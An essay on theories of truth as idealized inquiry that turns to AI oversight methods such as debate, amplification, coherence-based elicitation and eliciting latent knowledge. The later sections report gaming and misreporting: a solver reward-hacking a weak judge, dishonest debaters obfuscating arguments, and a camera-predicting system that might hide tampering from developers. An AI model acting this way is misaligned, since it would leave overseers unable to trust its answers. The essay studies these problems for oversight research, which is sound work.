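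Putnam was arguing against what he called metaphysical realism, the view that a theory could pass every test people might ever apply and still be false. We might all be brains in vats, for example, fed a consistent illusion. Putnam found this unintelligible. He argued that someone who had always been a brain in a vat would never have had contact with real vats, so that person's word "vat" would not refer to them. A realist will reply that we understand the story well enough to see that its victims are badly wrong about their situation, whatever their words refer to. Much of the dispute over truth and inquiry depends on whether such a story makes sense, because anyone who can make sense of a false ideal theory will reject the idea that truth is what an ideal theory contains.

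Putnam gave the account up in his Dewey Lectures, published in 1994. By then he no longer thought that understanding a sentence consists in being able to verify it. We understand the sentence "Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe", about a famous case of 1892, and if it is true, it is true because she killed them, whether or not anybody can establish that she did. Nobody ever thought that every killer could be identified. He added that "there are no intelligent extraterrestrials" might be true yet beyond even ideal verification. *Truth and Reality*, an essay on Putnam and the pragmatists, links the change to his turn to the philosophy of perception. If we perceive external things directly, that is an important step towards vindicating realism.

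Crispin Wright's *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) contains a version without any end point. A statement is superassertible if people can get a warrant for it, meaning good enough reason to assert it, and some such warrant would survive however closely they examined it and however much they improved their information. In symbols, there has to be a state of information $s$ that people can reach such that

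$$\text{for every } t \text{ that equals or improves on } s,\ P \text{ is warranted in } t.$$

A timetable gives a traveller a warrant for saying that the train leaves at nine, but the traveller would lose that warrant on reading the cancellation notice. Misleading evidence can also remove a warrant for a true statement. Suppose a drug doesn't work, early trials show this, and then a faked trial appears to show the opposite. The warrant for "the drug doesn't work" disappears until somebody exposes the fraud. The statement can still be superassertible, because $s$ can be a state late enough to include the exposure.

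The philosopher Hoffmann considers superassertibility the most promising way to identify truth with idealized warrant. Wright proposed it mainly for subjects such as comedy, where it makes little sense to suppose that the facts lie beyond all possible evidence. For example, a joke is not funny if nobody would find it funny, however well they understood it.

The versions idealize different features of actual inquiry:

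| Account | Time | Evidence | Reasoning | Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce, 1878 | Unlimited | Whatever investigation turns up | Scientific method | All who investigate, including later species |
| Later Peirce, Misak | As long as inquiry stays fruitful | Everything that would bear on the belief | Scientific method, broadly understood | No need for actual unanimity |
| Habermas, 1973 | As long as anyone has an objection | What the participants bring | Only the better argument counts | Everyone able to take part, as equals |
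| Putnam, 1981 and 1990 | Enough for the statement in question | Enough for the statement in question | Clear and rational | Anyone suitably placed |
| Wright, 1992 | No end point | A warrant that outlasts every improvement | Open to any degree of scrutiny | Anyone who can obtain the warrant |

### When shared evidence brings people together

Peirce wrote that investigation carries people with opposing views to the same conclusion "by a force outside of themselves". In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem, known as the merging of opinions, about when this happens to people who revise their credences by Bayes' rule.

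Two people who watch the same endless series of observations may start with very different expectations. As long as neither gives probability zero to anything the other considers possible, each can be certain in advance, given their own starting expectations, that their forecasts of everything still to come will become arbitrarily close. If the observations would eventually settle some hypothesis, their credences in it will also converge.

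For example, take a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and let the hypothesis be that it favours heads. A head is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true, so each head doubles the odds on it and each tail halves them. One person begins with a credence of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, and the other with 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Ten heads in a row multiply both people's odds by $2^{10} = 1024$:

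$$\tfrac19 \times 1024 \approx 113.8 \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{113.8}{114.8} \approx 0.991, \qquad 9 \times 1024 = 9216 \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{9216}{9217} \approx 0.9999.$$

The gap between their credences has shrunk from 0.8 to less than 0.01. Their odds still differ by the original factor of 81, but this hardly matters once both are nearly certain.

Real evidence is more mixed. If the coin does favour heads, about a third of the tosses will still be tails. Each tail cancels one head, so it takes about thirty tosses to get the effect of ten heads in a row. Starting credences also matter for much longer when they are extreme. A doubter who starts at one in a million needs twenty net doublings to reach even odds. The theorem doesn't specify how long agreement will take, so two people can satisfy its conditions and still disagree for their whole lives.

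### Where convergence breaks down

If someone starts with a credence of zero in a claim, their odds stay at zero however many times the evidence doubles them. A person can start there without being closed-minded. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance that a coin is exactly fair, and another spreads their credence evenly over every possible bias, which gives each exact value a probability of zero. After a million tosses with almost exactly half heads, the first is nearly certain that the coin is exactly fair. The second still gives exact fairness a probability of zero, though both give heads on the next toss a probability of about a half.

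A whole community can have the same gap. A theory that nobody has thought of gets no credence from anyone, and investigators may then converge on the best of the theories they do have, even if all of those are false. Peirce would have to answer that people who investigate for long enough also think of new theories. That is plausible for the history of science so far, but Bayes' rule doesn't ensure it.

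People can also disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose a laboratory keeps testing whether a chemical is harmful. If the laboratory is honest, it reports harm two thirds of the time when the chemical is harmful and one third of the time when it isn't. If it is corrupt, these figures are reversed. Two people start with a credence of 0.5 that the chemical is harmful, but one is 90% confident that the laboratory is honest and the other only 10%. After thousands of reports, two thirds of them finding harm, both can conclude that either the chemical is harmful and the laboratory honest, or the chemical is harmless and the laboratory corrupt. The first person ends up 90% confident of harm and the second 10%. The same reports led them to disagree, even though they started with the same credence in harm, ruled nothing out and reasoned without error.

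This is consistent with the theorem, because the two agree completely about which reports to expect next. To settle the question of harm, they need another kind of evidence, such as the laboratory's results on chemicals whose effects they already know. Long investigation would often include such checks, as a believer in idealized inquiry will say, but every check relies on a further source that people can also disagree about.

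Some rival theories make the same predictions about everything we could observe. In Newton's mechanics, we would see objects move in the same way whether the solar system is at rest in absolute space or drifting through it at a constant speed. Every observation is equally likely either way, so none changes the odds. If two people start with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 that the solar system is at rest, they will keep those probabilities however much they observe.

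Peirce would have denied that these people disagree about anything. In the 1878 essay he called it foolish for Catholics and Protestants to think they disagree about the wine of the sacrament if they expect exactly the same sensible effects from it. The British philosopher Michael Dummett argued instead, and Wright agrees, that if truth requires that inquiry could reach a verdict, we cannot assume a statement is either true or false when nothing guarantees a verdict on it. An answer key based on idealized inquiry would therefore need a permanent "not settled" label, whereas the evidence standard uses that label for questions that are open today. Both responses are easier to accept for absolute rest than for ordinary events that left no trace, which Peirce called "buried secrets".

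Even when investigators converge, we can ask why. A physicist will say that measurements of the speed of light agree because light has a certain speed and the instruments respond to it. Someone who holds that light has this speed *because* the measurements would agree cannot give that explanation without circularity. Peirce's phrase about an outside force sounds like the physicist's answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he did not reject the correspondence account outright, and objected only that it gives a nominal definition, cut off from experience, belief and doubt.

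Long and careful inquiry may be an excellent guide to what is true without being what makes it true, so it seems best to treat these as separate claims. Anyone who only wants a standard for labelling statements can accept that inquiry is an excellent guide and leave the question of what makes statements true to philosophers. But even as a labelling standard, inquiry doesn't give the right answer for some statements.

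### The conditional fallacy

In 1978 the philosopher Robert Shope described a mistake, now called the conditional fallacy, that he found in many philosophical definitions. It can arise when someone defines what a thing is like by how it would behave in a test, and the test would change the thing. Girard and Moretti, in *Antirealism and the conditional fallacy*, recall a well-known example about a shy chameleon. Suppose "green" means "would look green to a normal person who observed it closely in daylight". The chameleon is green as it sits in the dark, but it blushes red whenever anyone comes near, so by this definition it isn't green.

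Definitions of truth by ideal inquiry have the same form:

$$P \text{ is true} \iff \text{if inquiry were complete, investigators would believe } P.$$

Now let $P$ be the statement "Inquiry has not reached its end," which is plainly true. The definition implies that investigators would believe it if inquiry were complete. But completing inquiry would make the statement false, so investigators with all the evidence and no errors in their reasoning would not believe it.

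Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher of religion, had found a related problem in 1982 by starting from the opposite statement, "Inquiry is complete." In outline, his argument runs:

1. Take any possible situation in which inquiry is complete. There, "Inquiry is complete" is true.
2. By the definition, investigators would believe this statement if inquiry were complete. In this situation it is, so they do believe it.
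3. Therefore, in every possible situation where inquiry is complete, investigators believe that it is.
4. So if inquiry were complete, investigators would believe that it was.
5. By the definition, read in the other direction, "Inquiry is complete" is true right now.

Plantinga argued that a definition of truth should hold necessarily, and that on a standard view of necessity, ideal conditions must then obtain necessarily too. These conditions include someone ideally placed to know things. No human being exists necessarily, so he concluded that the only sensible way to tie truth to ideal belief is to believe in God.

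Few philosophers have taken the argument as support for theism. Wright points out that it proves too much. Even a realist would be inclined to say that a statement is true if and only if an omniscient being, if there were one, would believe it, and the same five steps would turn this claim into a proof that an omniscient being exists. Other critics of end-point accounts have looked for a realism without Plantinga's theology. *How Not to Be an Anti-Realist* (2012), for instance, starts from Habermas's later "pragmatic realism", whereas Plantinga recommends a return to Thomas Aquinas.

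### Attempts to repair the definition

A pragmatist might drop half of the definition, the claim that whatever ideal investigators would believe is true. This would block Plantinga's argument, whose last step depends on that claim, but the pragmatist would have to admit that an ideal theory could be false, which Putnam had set out to deny. The first example would also remain a counterexample to the other half, the claim that ideal investigators would believe every truth, because "Inquiry has not reached its end" is a truth that they would not believe.

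Adding a date to the statement is more promising. If inquiry were ever complete, historians could still report that it was incomplete in 1978, so ideal investigators would believe the dated version. But a date doesn't help with "Inquiry will never reach its end", which is closer to the statement Wright uses. Inquiry may well never end, but if it did, the statement would be false whatever its date. The investigators would have to judge our world, where inquiry stops short, using only evidence from a different world.

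Putnam's 1990 view suggests another repair, giving each statement its own ideal conditions. Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, explain that the claim that people could judge every statement in a single set of conditions is much stronger than the claim that each statement has some conditions in which people could judge it. Plantinga's argument needs the stronger claim, because the weaker one doesn't let us assume that the conditions for judging "Conditions are ideal" are the ideal conditions that statement describes.

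Wright doubts that this is enough. Someone standing in a well-lit study with a clear head is well placed to judge whether there is a chair, and seems equally well placed to judge whether those conditions hold. Brogaard and Salerno found a statement for which the overlap is certain: "Conditions are ideal for judging some statement or other." If conditions are ideal for judging *that* statement, then they are ideal for judging some statement, so it is true. By the same reasoning as before, it is also necessarily true. Every possible world would then have to contain somebody to do the judging, and a universe in which no mind ever arose would be impossible. They regard this as a form of idealism, which most people who connect truth with inquiry would not want.

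The simpler kind of counterexample also still works. "Nobody is observing the study" may be true all night, but anyone who gets into a good position to check will make it false.

Girard and Moretti instead attack the logic, arguing that these proofs are valid only on controversial metaphysical assumptions that someone who ties truth to inquiry need not accept. The step most open to doubt is the fourth in Plantinga's argument, which moves from what holds in every possible situation to what *would* hold if inquiry were complete. Philosophers disagree about that step when the "if" clause describes something impossible. Brogaard and Salerno had considered a similar reply. They argued that using it against their own example would require saying that nobody could ever be well placed to judge whether conditions are good for judging something, when in fact we often are. The reply is also of little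 use against the statement that inquiry has not reached its end, since that example requires only that fully informed people would not be wrong about their own situation.

Wright's repair changes the form of the definition. The condition about ideal inquiry moves to the front and governs everything after it:

$$\text{If people judged } P \text{ in good enough conditions, then } (P \text{ would be true} \iff \text{they would believe } P).$$

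The comparison is now between what people would believe in those conditions and what would be true in those same conditions. If inquiry were complete, "Inquiry has not reached its end" would be false and nobody would believe it, so truth and belief match. They also match for the chameleon, which would be red and look red. Wright argues that this version also handles the knowability paradox, an argument about truths that nobody could ever know, and that it leaves room for truths like the one about Lizzie Borden. A witness to the killings would have been well placed to judge, even though nobody today can be. On this view, Putnam gave up more than he needed to in 1994.

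The repair has two drawbacks. First, if "good enough conditions" just means "whatever conditions would make people right", the principle is trivial and any realist could accept it. Wright therefore requires that someone could in principle spell the conditions out, starting from our ordinary idea of a careful check and adding what science teaches about sources of error, though he admits that this remains vague. Second, the principle no longer defines truth. It covers what would be true if people investigated properly, and by itself it implies nothing about a statement that nobody is in a position to judge.

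We can infer what is true now from what inquiry would find only if we know that investigating the statement would not change its truth. This condition fails for statements about inquiry itself, about who is watching, or about what people will never check. It holds for most of science and all of mathematics. Research doesn't change whether the unit distance conjecture is true, so investigators would find what was the case all along, and the label under this standard is "false" in both April and June 2026. Superassertibility gives the same label, because the specialists' reasons for believing the conjecture would not have survived the disproof, and a warrant for calling it false was already there to find.

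## Procedures that try to approximate idealized inquiry

A developer who labels statements by idealized inquiry can't wait for that inquiry to end, so they have to estimate its outcome with the help of judges who have limited time and knowledge. Researchers have proposed three main ways to improve the estimate. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. In amplification, a person splits a question into small parts for AI assistants to answer. Coherence-based elicitation uses no judges and looks for the labels that fit together best according to a model.

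### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game:

1. Two systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes both systems better at winning.

After training, a system can simply answer questions, without a debate.

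The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, a system does best by telling the truth, because its opponent would expose anything else. Irving and colleagues say that whether the assumption holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

A complete inquiry would work through every argument, objection and reply, which together form a tree far too large for anyone to read. A debate follows one path through that tree. If both sides always make their best move, the result is evidence about the whole tree, much as a game of Go between two strong players is evidence about which opening move was better.

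The best-known theoretical result replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one AI system offers this judge a solution, the judge can handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as drawing up a timetable without clashes. With two systems debating optimally, it can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but perhaps an astronomical amount of time. If $H$ is the judge's verdict on a question $q$ after the statements $x_0, x_1, \ldots$, the system arguing for "yes" can always win when

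$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = \text{yes}.$$

The debater has an opening statement that leaves it with a good answer to whatever its opponent replies, and so on until the debate ends.

Suppose, for example, that a claimant says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. A challenger asks for the count in each half. The claimant has to give two numbers that add up to seven, perhaps four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The challenger knows that the only primes in the upper half are 11 and 13, so it disputes that count, and the claimant has to split that range again. After four splits the claimant is defending a claim about a single number, such as "15 is prime", which the judge can check. A hundred splits are enough for the numbers below $2^{100}$, which are far too many to count one by one.

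However, the challenger has to know which half is wrong every time, and for huge ranges that takes enormous computing power. Irving and colleagues therefore describe these results only as analogies. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out a complete argument that people could check, so they can no longer narrow the debate to one disputed point.

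Like the fair discussion that Habermas described, debate can't supply missing evidence. Two systems can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. Debate therefore approximates unlimited reasoning about the available evidence better than it approximates unlimited investigation.

### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can exploit its opponent's limited computing power by making an argument so complicated that nobody can find the mistake. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) credits Barnes and Christiano with identifying this problem in 2020. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), they had organized debates between people, mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics questions.

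Factoring provides a simple example of the problem. A quick test can show that a very large product of two primes isn't prime, but there is no known way to find its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose a dishonest claimant says that such a number is prime, divides the candidates for its smaller factor into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both systems can work out that one of these ten claims is false, but neither can tell which. The challenger has to guess, and nine times out of ten it attacks a true claim and loses.

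Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake. One system, the prover, splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how probable it thinks the possible combinations of true and false subclaims are. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. Apart from a scaling factor that grows each round, the prover earns

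$$s\,(z-p),$$

where $p$ is the estimator's probability, $z$ is 1 if the subclaim turns out true and 0 if it doesn't, and $s$ is $+1$ for "too low" and $-1$ for "too high". Only in the last round does human judgment determine $z$. Before that, the protocol draws it from the estimator's probabilities for the next set of subclaims, so the prover gains by finding inconsistencies.

In the factoring example, the estimator can assign each of the ten claims a probability of 0.9, on the basis that exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. If the prover then picks a claim at random and labels its probability too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so the trick gains it nothing on average.

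Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this against any dishonest prover with only somewhat more computation than the prover uses. But the computation grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so provers have to split their arguments into very few subclaims at each step.

An honest prover also needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to errors in any of its parts. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most $\rho\epsilon$ of changing. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so $\rho=4$.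 For an argument that fails if any one of its $q$ steps fails, $\rho=q$.

If the debate has $d$ levels below the original question, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$. With $\rho=4$ and five levels, this is 1/4096, a weak training signal. And if the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its case even when the conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, but the procedure can therefore miss truths that a longer inquiry would establish. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

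### How debate has done in experiments

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested both methods on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read and quote the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. The judges saw only the debate. Debate helped both human and model judges more than consultancy did. Selecting for more persuasive arguments made model judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. This would be expected if lies are harder to defend than to refute.

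But a judge who can't read the story benefits from any genuine quote. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks, such as mathematics and logic problems, in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but where the debaters had no extra information, judges did little or no better than they did without help. Much of the earlier gain may therefore have come from debaters passing on information rather than exposing bad arguments.

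Later experiments tested people who started with the wrong idea. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics to judge 121 claims. Debate made both groups about 7 percentage points more accurate. With a single adviser, the sceptics became 5 points more accurate and the mainstream group 7 points less accurate.

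In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with a total of 507 human judges. They chose topics that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and had about half the judges start with a false general belief about the topic.

| Experiment and judges | Accuracy without help | With one adviser | With debate |
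|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 61.4% (adviser group), 63.2% (debate group) | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 51.3% (adviser group), 41.3% (debate group) | 48.8% | 57.6% |

The last row shows a real improvement, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that judges would get by guessing between the two answers. Language models did not benefit reliably either. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. In panels of similar models, a lone judge switched to the others' answer more often when its own answer was right than when it was wrong, which is the opposite of what would make debate useful.

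Two other studies cast doubt on how large an advantage the truth has. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetoric aimed at human biases moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations with a single persuader. True claims were more persuasive than false ones, but the difference was smaller for AI persuaders than for human ones, and it may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive. This second result is weaker evidence against debate, because a debate has an opponent who can point out falsehoods.

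*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate works. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticized it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A single critique did about as well as a longer exchange, whereas in the PSPACE theorem each extra round lets the judge decide harder questions.

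All these experiments measured judges' accuracy without using the verdicts to train the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train on the verdicts in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A Gemini model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticize solutions, and a weaker Gemini model decided whether each solution was right. The solver's reward was the share of eight votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

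Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy and kept accuracy near that peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. This worked only with a limit on the length of critiques. In earlier runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length. The gain of two points is small, but keeping accuracy near its peak may matter more, because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

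### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed building up answers to hard questions from answers to easier ones. In the version that *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls imitative amplification, the training runs like this:

1. A person receives a question that is too large to answer alone and splits it into smaller ones.
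2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. Training adjusts the model so that it predicts the person's final answer directly from the original question.
4. The improved model becomes the assistant for the next, harder set of questions.

Someone asking whether a minimum wage reduces employment might have one copy of the model summarize the studies of restaurants, another check how each study chose its comparison regions, and a third estimate how many studies with dull results were never published. In the next round, each copy can answer as if it had assistants of its own. If each question leads to ten smaller ones, after five rounds the model is imitating a tree with 100,000 questions at the bottom. A user still needs only a single run of the model to get the answer.

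The method assumes that people can split hard questions into parts that someone can answer without understanding the whole. Some problems may not split this way. For example, a person may have to study a subject for months before knowing which smaller questions to ask.

Mistakes must also not build up. Suppose every person or model in the tree is right 99% of the time when given correct answers to work with, and each answer needs all ten of the answers below it to be right. With one level of helpers, the final answer is right with probability $0.99^{11}$, or about 90%. With two levels, 111 answers must be right, and the probability falls to about 33%. The probability is much higher if each answer rests on several independent lines of evidence, so that one mistake doesn't make it wrong. Stability therefore matters here as much as in prover-estimator debate.

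Christiano and colleagues tested amplification in algorithmic environments, where the model learned complex behaviour efficiently without any external reward. Such problems divide into subquestions much more neatly than a dispute in economics does. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that amplification resembles debate, since both reduce a hard question to pieces small enough for a person to judge. But basic amplification has no opponent with a reason to look for the weakest piece, so a mistake in a subquestion can more easily reach the final answer unnoticed.

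### Coherence-based elicitation

A model may already have learned more from its training text than the available labellers know. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to bring this knowledge out without giving the model any correct labels. Their algorithm searches for labels that fit together:

1. It gives random labels to a few statements, typically eight.
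2. It picks another statement and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of all the other labels.
3. It removes contradictions, such as two different answers to a mathematics problem both labelled "true".
4. It keeps the change if the set as a whole now scores better. It sometimes keeps a change for the worse as well, but less and less often as the search goes on.
5. It repeats these steps, and the researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

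The score for a set of labels $D$ is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labels}) - \text{number of contradictions}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the label on statement $x_i$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others.

On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, a model trained on its own labels was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 92.0% for a model trained on the correct labels. On checking solutions to school mathematics problems, the figures were 77.0% and 78.1%. When the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, the method was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators. Wen and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test material in their original training.

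An old objection to coherence as a test of truth is that falsehoods can be coherent too. A careful liar's story, for example, contains no contradictions. The algorithm's score has this problem. Suppose the algorithm has to label four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same pair for cheating on a software test and writing correct code. It can avoid contradictions by calling honesty and correct code more harmless, or by calling lying and cheating more harmless.

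These two sets of labels differ in how well they fit the model's understanding of the word "harmless", which it learned from an enormous amount of text. The labels therefore have to be consistent with that text as well as with one another, and few novels would be. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes this reply more precise by proving that the approach succeeds when the model's starting expectations closely approximate the process that produced the data. This answers the objection for arbitrary fictions, but not for a mistake that runs through the text itself, such as the stomach-acid theory of ulcers in a library from 1975.

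The text also contains many rival outlooks, each fairly coherent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods of this family on political statements from a fact-checking website. They labelled each statement for accuracy and for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. Even when instructed to judge accuracy, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better, which means they had found a coherent pattern other than the intended one. The methods also labelled political value judgments about as confidently as mathematics, although value judgments have no correct label.

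These tests used older Llama models without step-by-step reasoning, and a variant of Wen and colleagues' algorithm that needs less compute, so the error rates may not generalize. But Wen and colleagues found a similar weakness. When they secretly defined a "better" poem as one that mentions the sun, their algorithm did no better than chance. The algorithm can find only a pattern that already stands out to the model, and sometimes another pattern stands out more than truth does.

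### From known answers to unknown ones

Almost all these experiments use questions with known answers. They show that the right help can bring a weak judge closer to answers that better-informed people already have, but not that it would lead to an answer that nobody has.

Whoever wrote the answer key also decided what counted as success. In the Covid-19 experiment, experts wrote the key by checking each claim against journal articles. The public disagreed about these claims, but the experts considered most of them settled.

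In most of these experiments, at least one of the AI systems could probably also work out or look up the answer. On an open question, both debaters may lack the decisive argument. If two systems had debated the unit distance conjecture in April 2026, the one arguing that it was false would have needed to find the disproof, or something close to it. Otherwise, the judge would have heard the same reasons that had persuaded most specialists to believe it. A coherence-based method would probably have favoured the conjecture too, since it fitted well with what mathematicians had written.

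Failure is also harder to notice without an answer key. Canavan and colleagues warn that an unsupervised method can fail silently, for example when developers use it to find illegal behaviour by AI systems that people would miss. Developers can partly address this by testing on questions that are open now but will probably be settled soon. They could record the verdicts of debates about unproved conjectures or unfinished experiments, and score them when the results arrive. This would show whether a procedure can reach correct answers before people know them, although, as with forecasts, questions that are settled soon may not be typical of other open questions.

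### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even a procedure that gives very good verdicts does not determine what the model learns from them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with an AI system that predicts what cameras will show after various actions. Another program picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The predicting system may have inferred that the footage is fake, because this helps it to predict the next frame, and the developers want it to report this to them.

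The obvious approach, training the system on questions such as "Did anyone tamper with the camera?" in cases where people are sure of the answer, cannot distinguish between two policies. The system could answer from its own model of what happened, or it could predict what a person who saw the evidence would conclude and report that. These answers differ only when people are wrong, for instance when the tampering is good enough to fool everyone. As long as people are right in the training cases, the training does not favor the first policy, as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains for ordinary questions.

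Mistakes in the labels favour a model that predicts what people would say over one that reports the truth, and removing every mistake only makes the two score equally. Something else about the training then has to determine which one develops, perhaps which policy is simpler to learn, and developers can't count on this favouring the truth. Predicting what people would say may well be easier for a model that has learned from their writing.

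Better evaluators reduce the difference between a policy of reporting what they would conclude and one of accurately reporting the model's own information. If tampering fools an unaided person in 10% of cases and debate reduces this to 1%, a model that follows the first policy is wrong in 1% of cases instead of 10%. Amplification and more careful investigation could reduce the figure further. But the two policies still give different answers wherever the model has information that its evaluators would not discover, and those evaluators' labels cannot show which policy it has learned.

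The remaining errors are also concentrated in the cases that are hardest for people to check, and a program that searches for actions with good-looking results will tend to find those cases. An error rate that is 1% on ordinary cases may therefore be much higher on the cases the program selects.

Researchers have tried to avoid relying on the evaluators by reading a model's knowledge from its internal activity. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, had some success with models they had trained to make mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared, but they already knew the right answers in these tests.

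## Truths that no inquiry will reach

Debate, amplification and similar procedures estimate what a long inquiry would conclude, so they assume it would reach a conclusion. On some questions it never would. For example, it either rained in Athens on the day Socrates turned thirty or it didn't. People in Athens knew at the time, but no record of that day's weather survives, and nobody even knows the date. A model still has to respond if a user asks, and a developer who trains it on such questions still has to grade the answer.

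### Hidden facts and missing facts

The rain is a lost fact. Peirce held that the truth is what investigators are fated to agree on, and in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* he raised the problem that such facts pose for his view. He mentions forgotten details of history, the lost books of the ancients, and atoms that go on colliding after all life has ended. He replied that it is "unphilosophical" to suppose that investigation, carried far enough, would leave any clear question unanswered. He pointed out that a few years earlier nobody would have said that we could learn what the stars are made of.

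Some lost facts can be recovered. Since 2023, researchers have used X-ray scans and machine learning to read passages of scrolls from Herculaneum that were charred by the eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD and are too fragile to unroll. But the starlight and the scrolls both carried traces that later investigators could find. More time doesn't help when no trace survives, and time mostly destroys traces. Peirce's reply is therefore too optimistic about the rain, though hardly anyone would doubt that there is a fact about it.

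Some events are out of our reach from the start. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, light that leaves a sufficiently distant galaxy today will never arrive here, so we will never find out whether a star there exploded today. An astronomer in that galaxy could see the explosion. That astronomer could never find out what is happening here, but this gives us no reason to doubt that things are happening here. In the same way, whether the star exploded is also a fact, even though we can't discover it.

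In mathematics it is less clear that there is always a fact to find. Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers (the points on a line) than whole numbers, although both are infinite. His continuum hypothesis says that no set of real numbers has a size in between. Kurt Gödel showed in 1940 that the standard axioms of set theory cannot refute the hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it, assuming in both cases that the axioms are consistent. Gödel still thought the hypothesis was either true or false, and that mathematicians might find new axioms to settle it. Others, such as Joel David Hamkins, think there are many equally legitimate universes of sets, and that the question has no single answer because the hypothesis holds in some of them and fails in others.

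The dispute is about sets of this kind, not everything the axioms leave open. If the axioms didn't decide whether some equation has a solution in whole numbers, the equation would have none, because checking a solution by arithmetic would prove that one exists.

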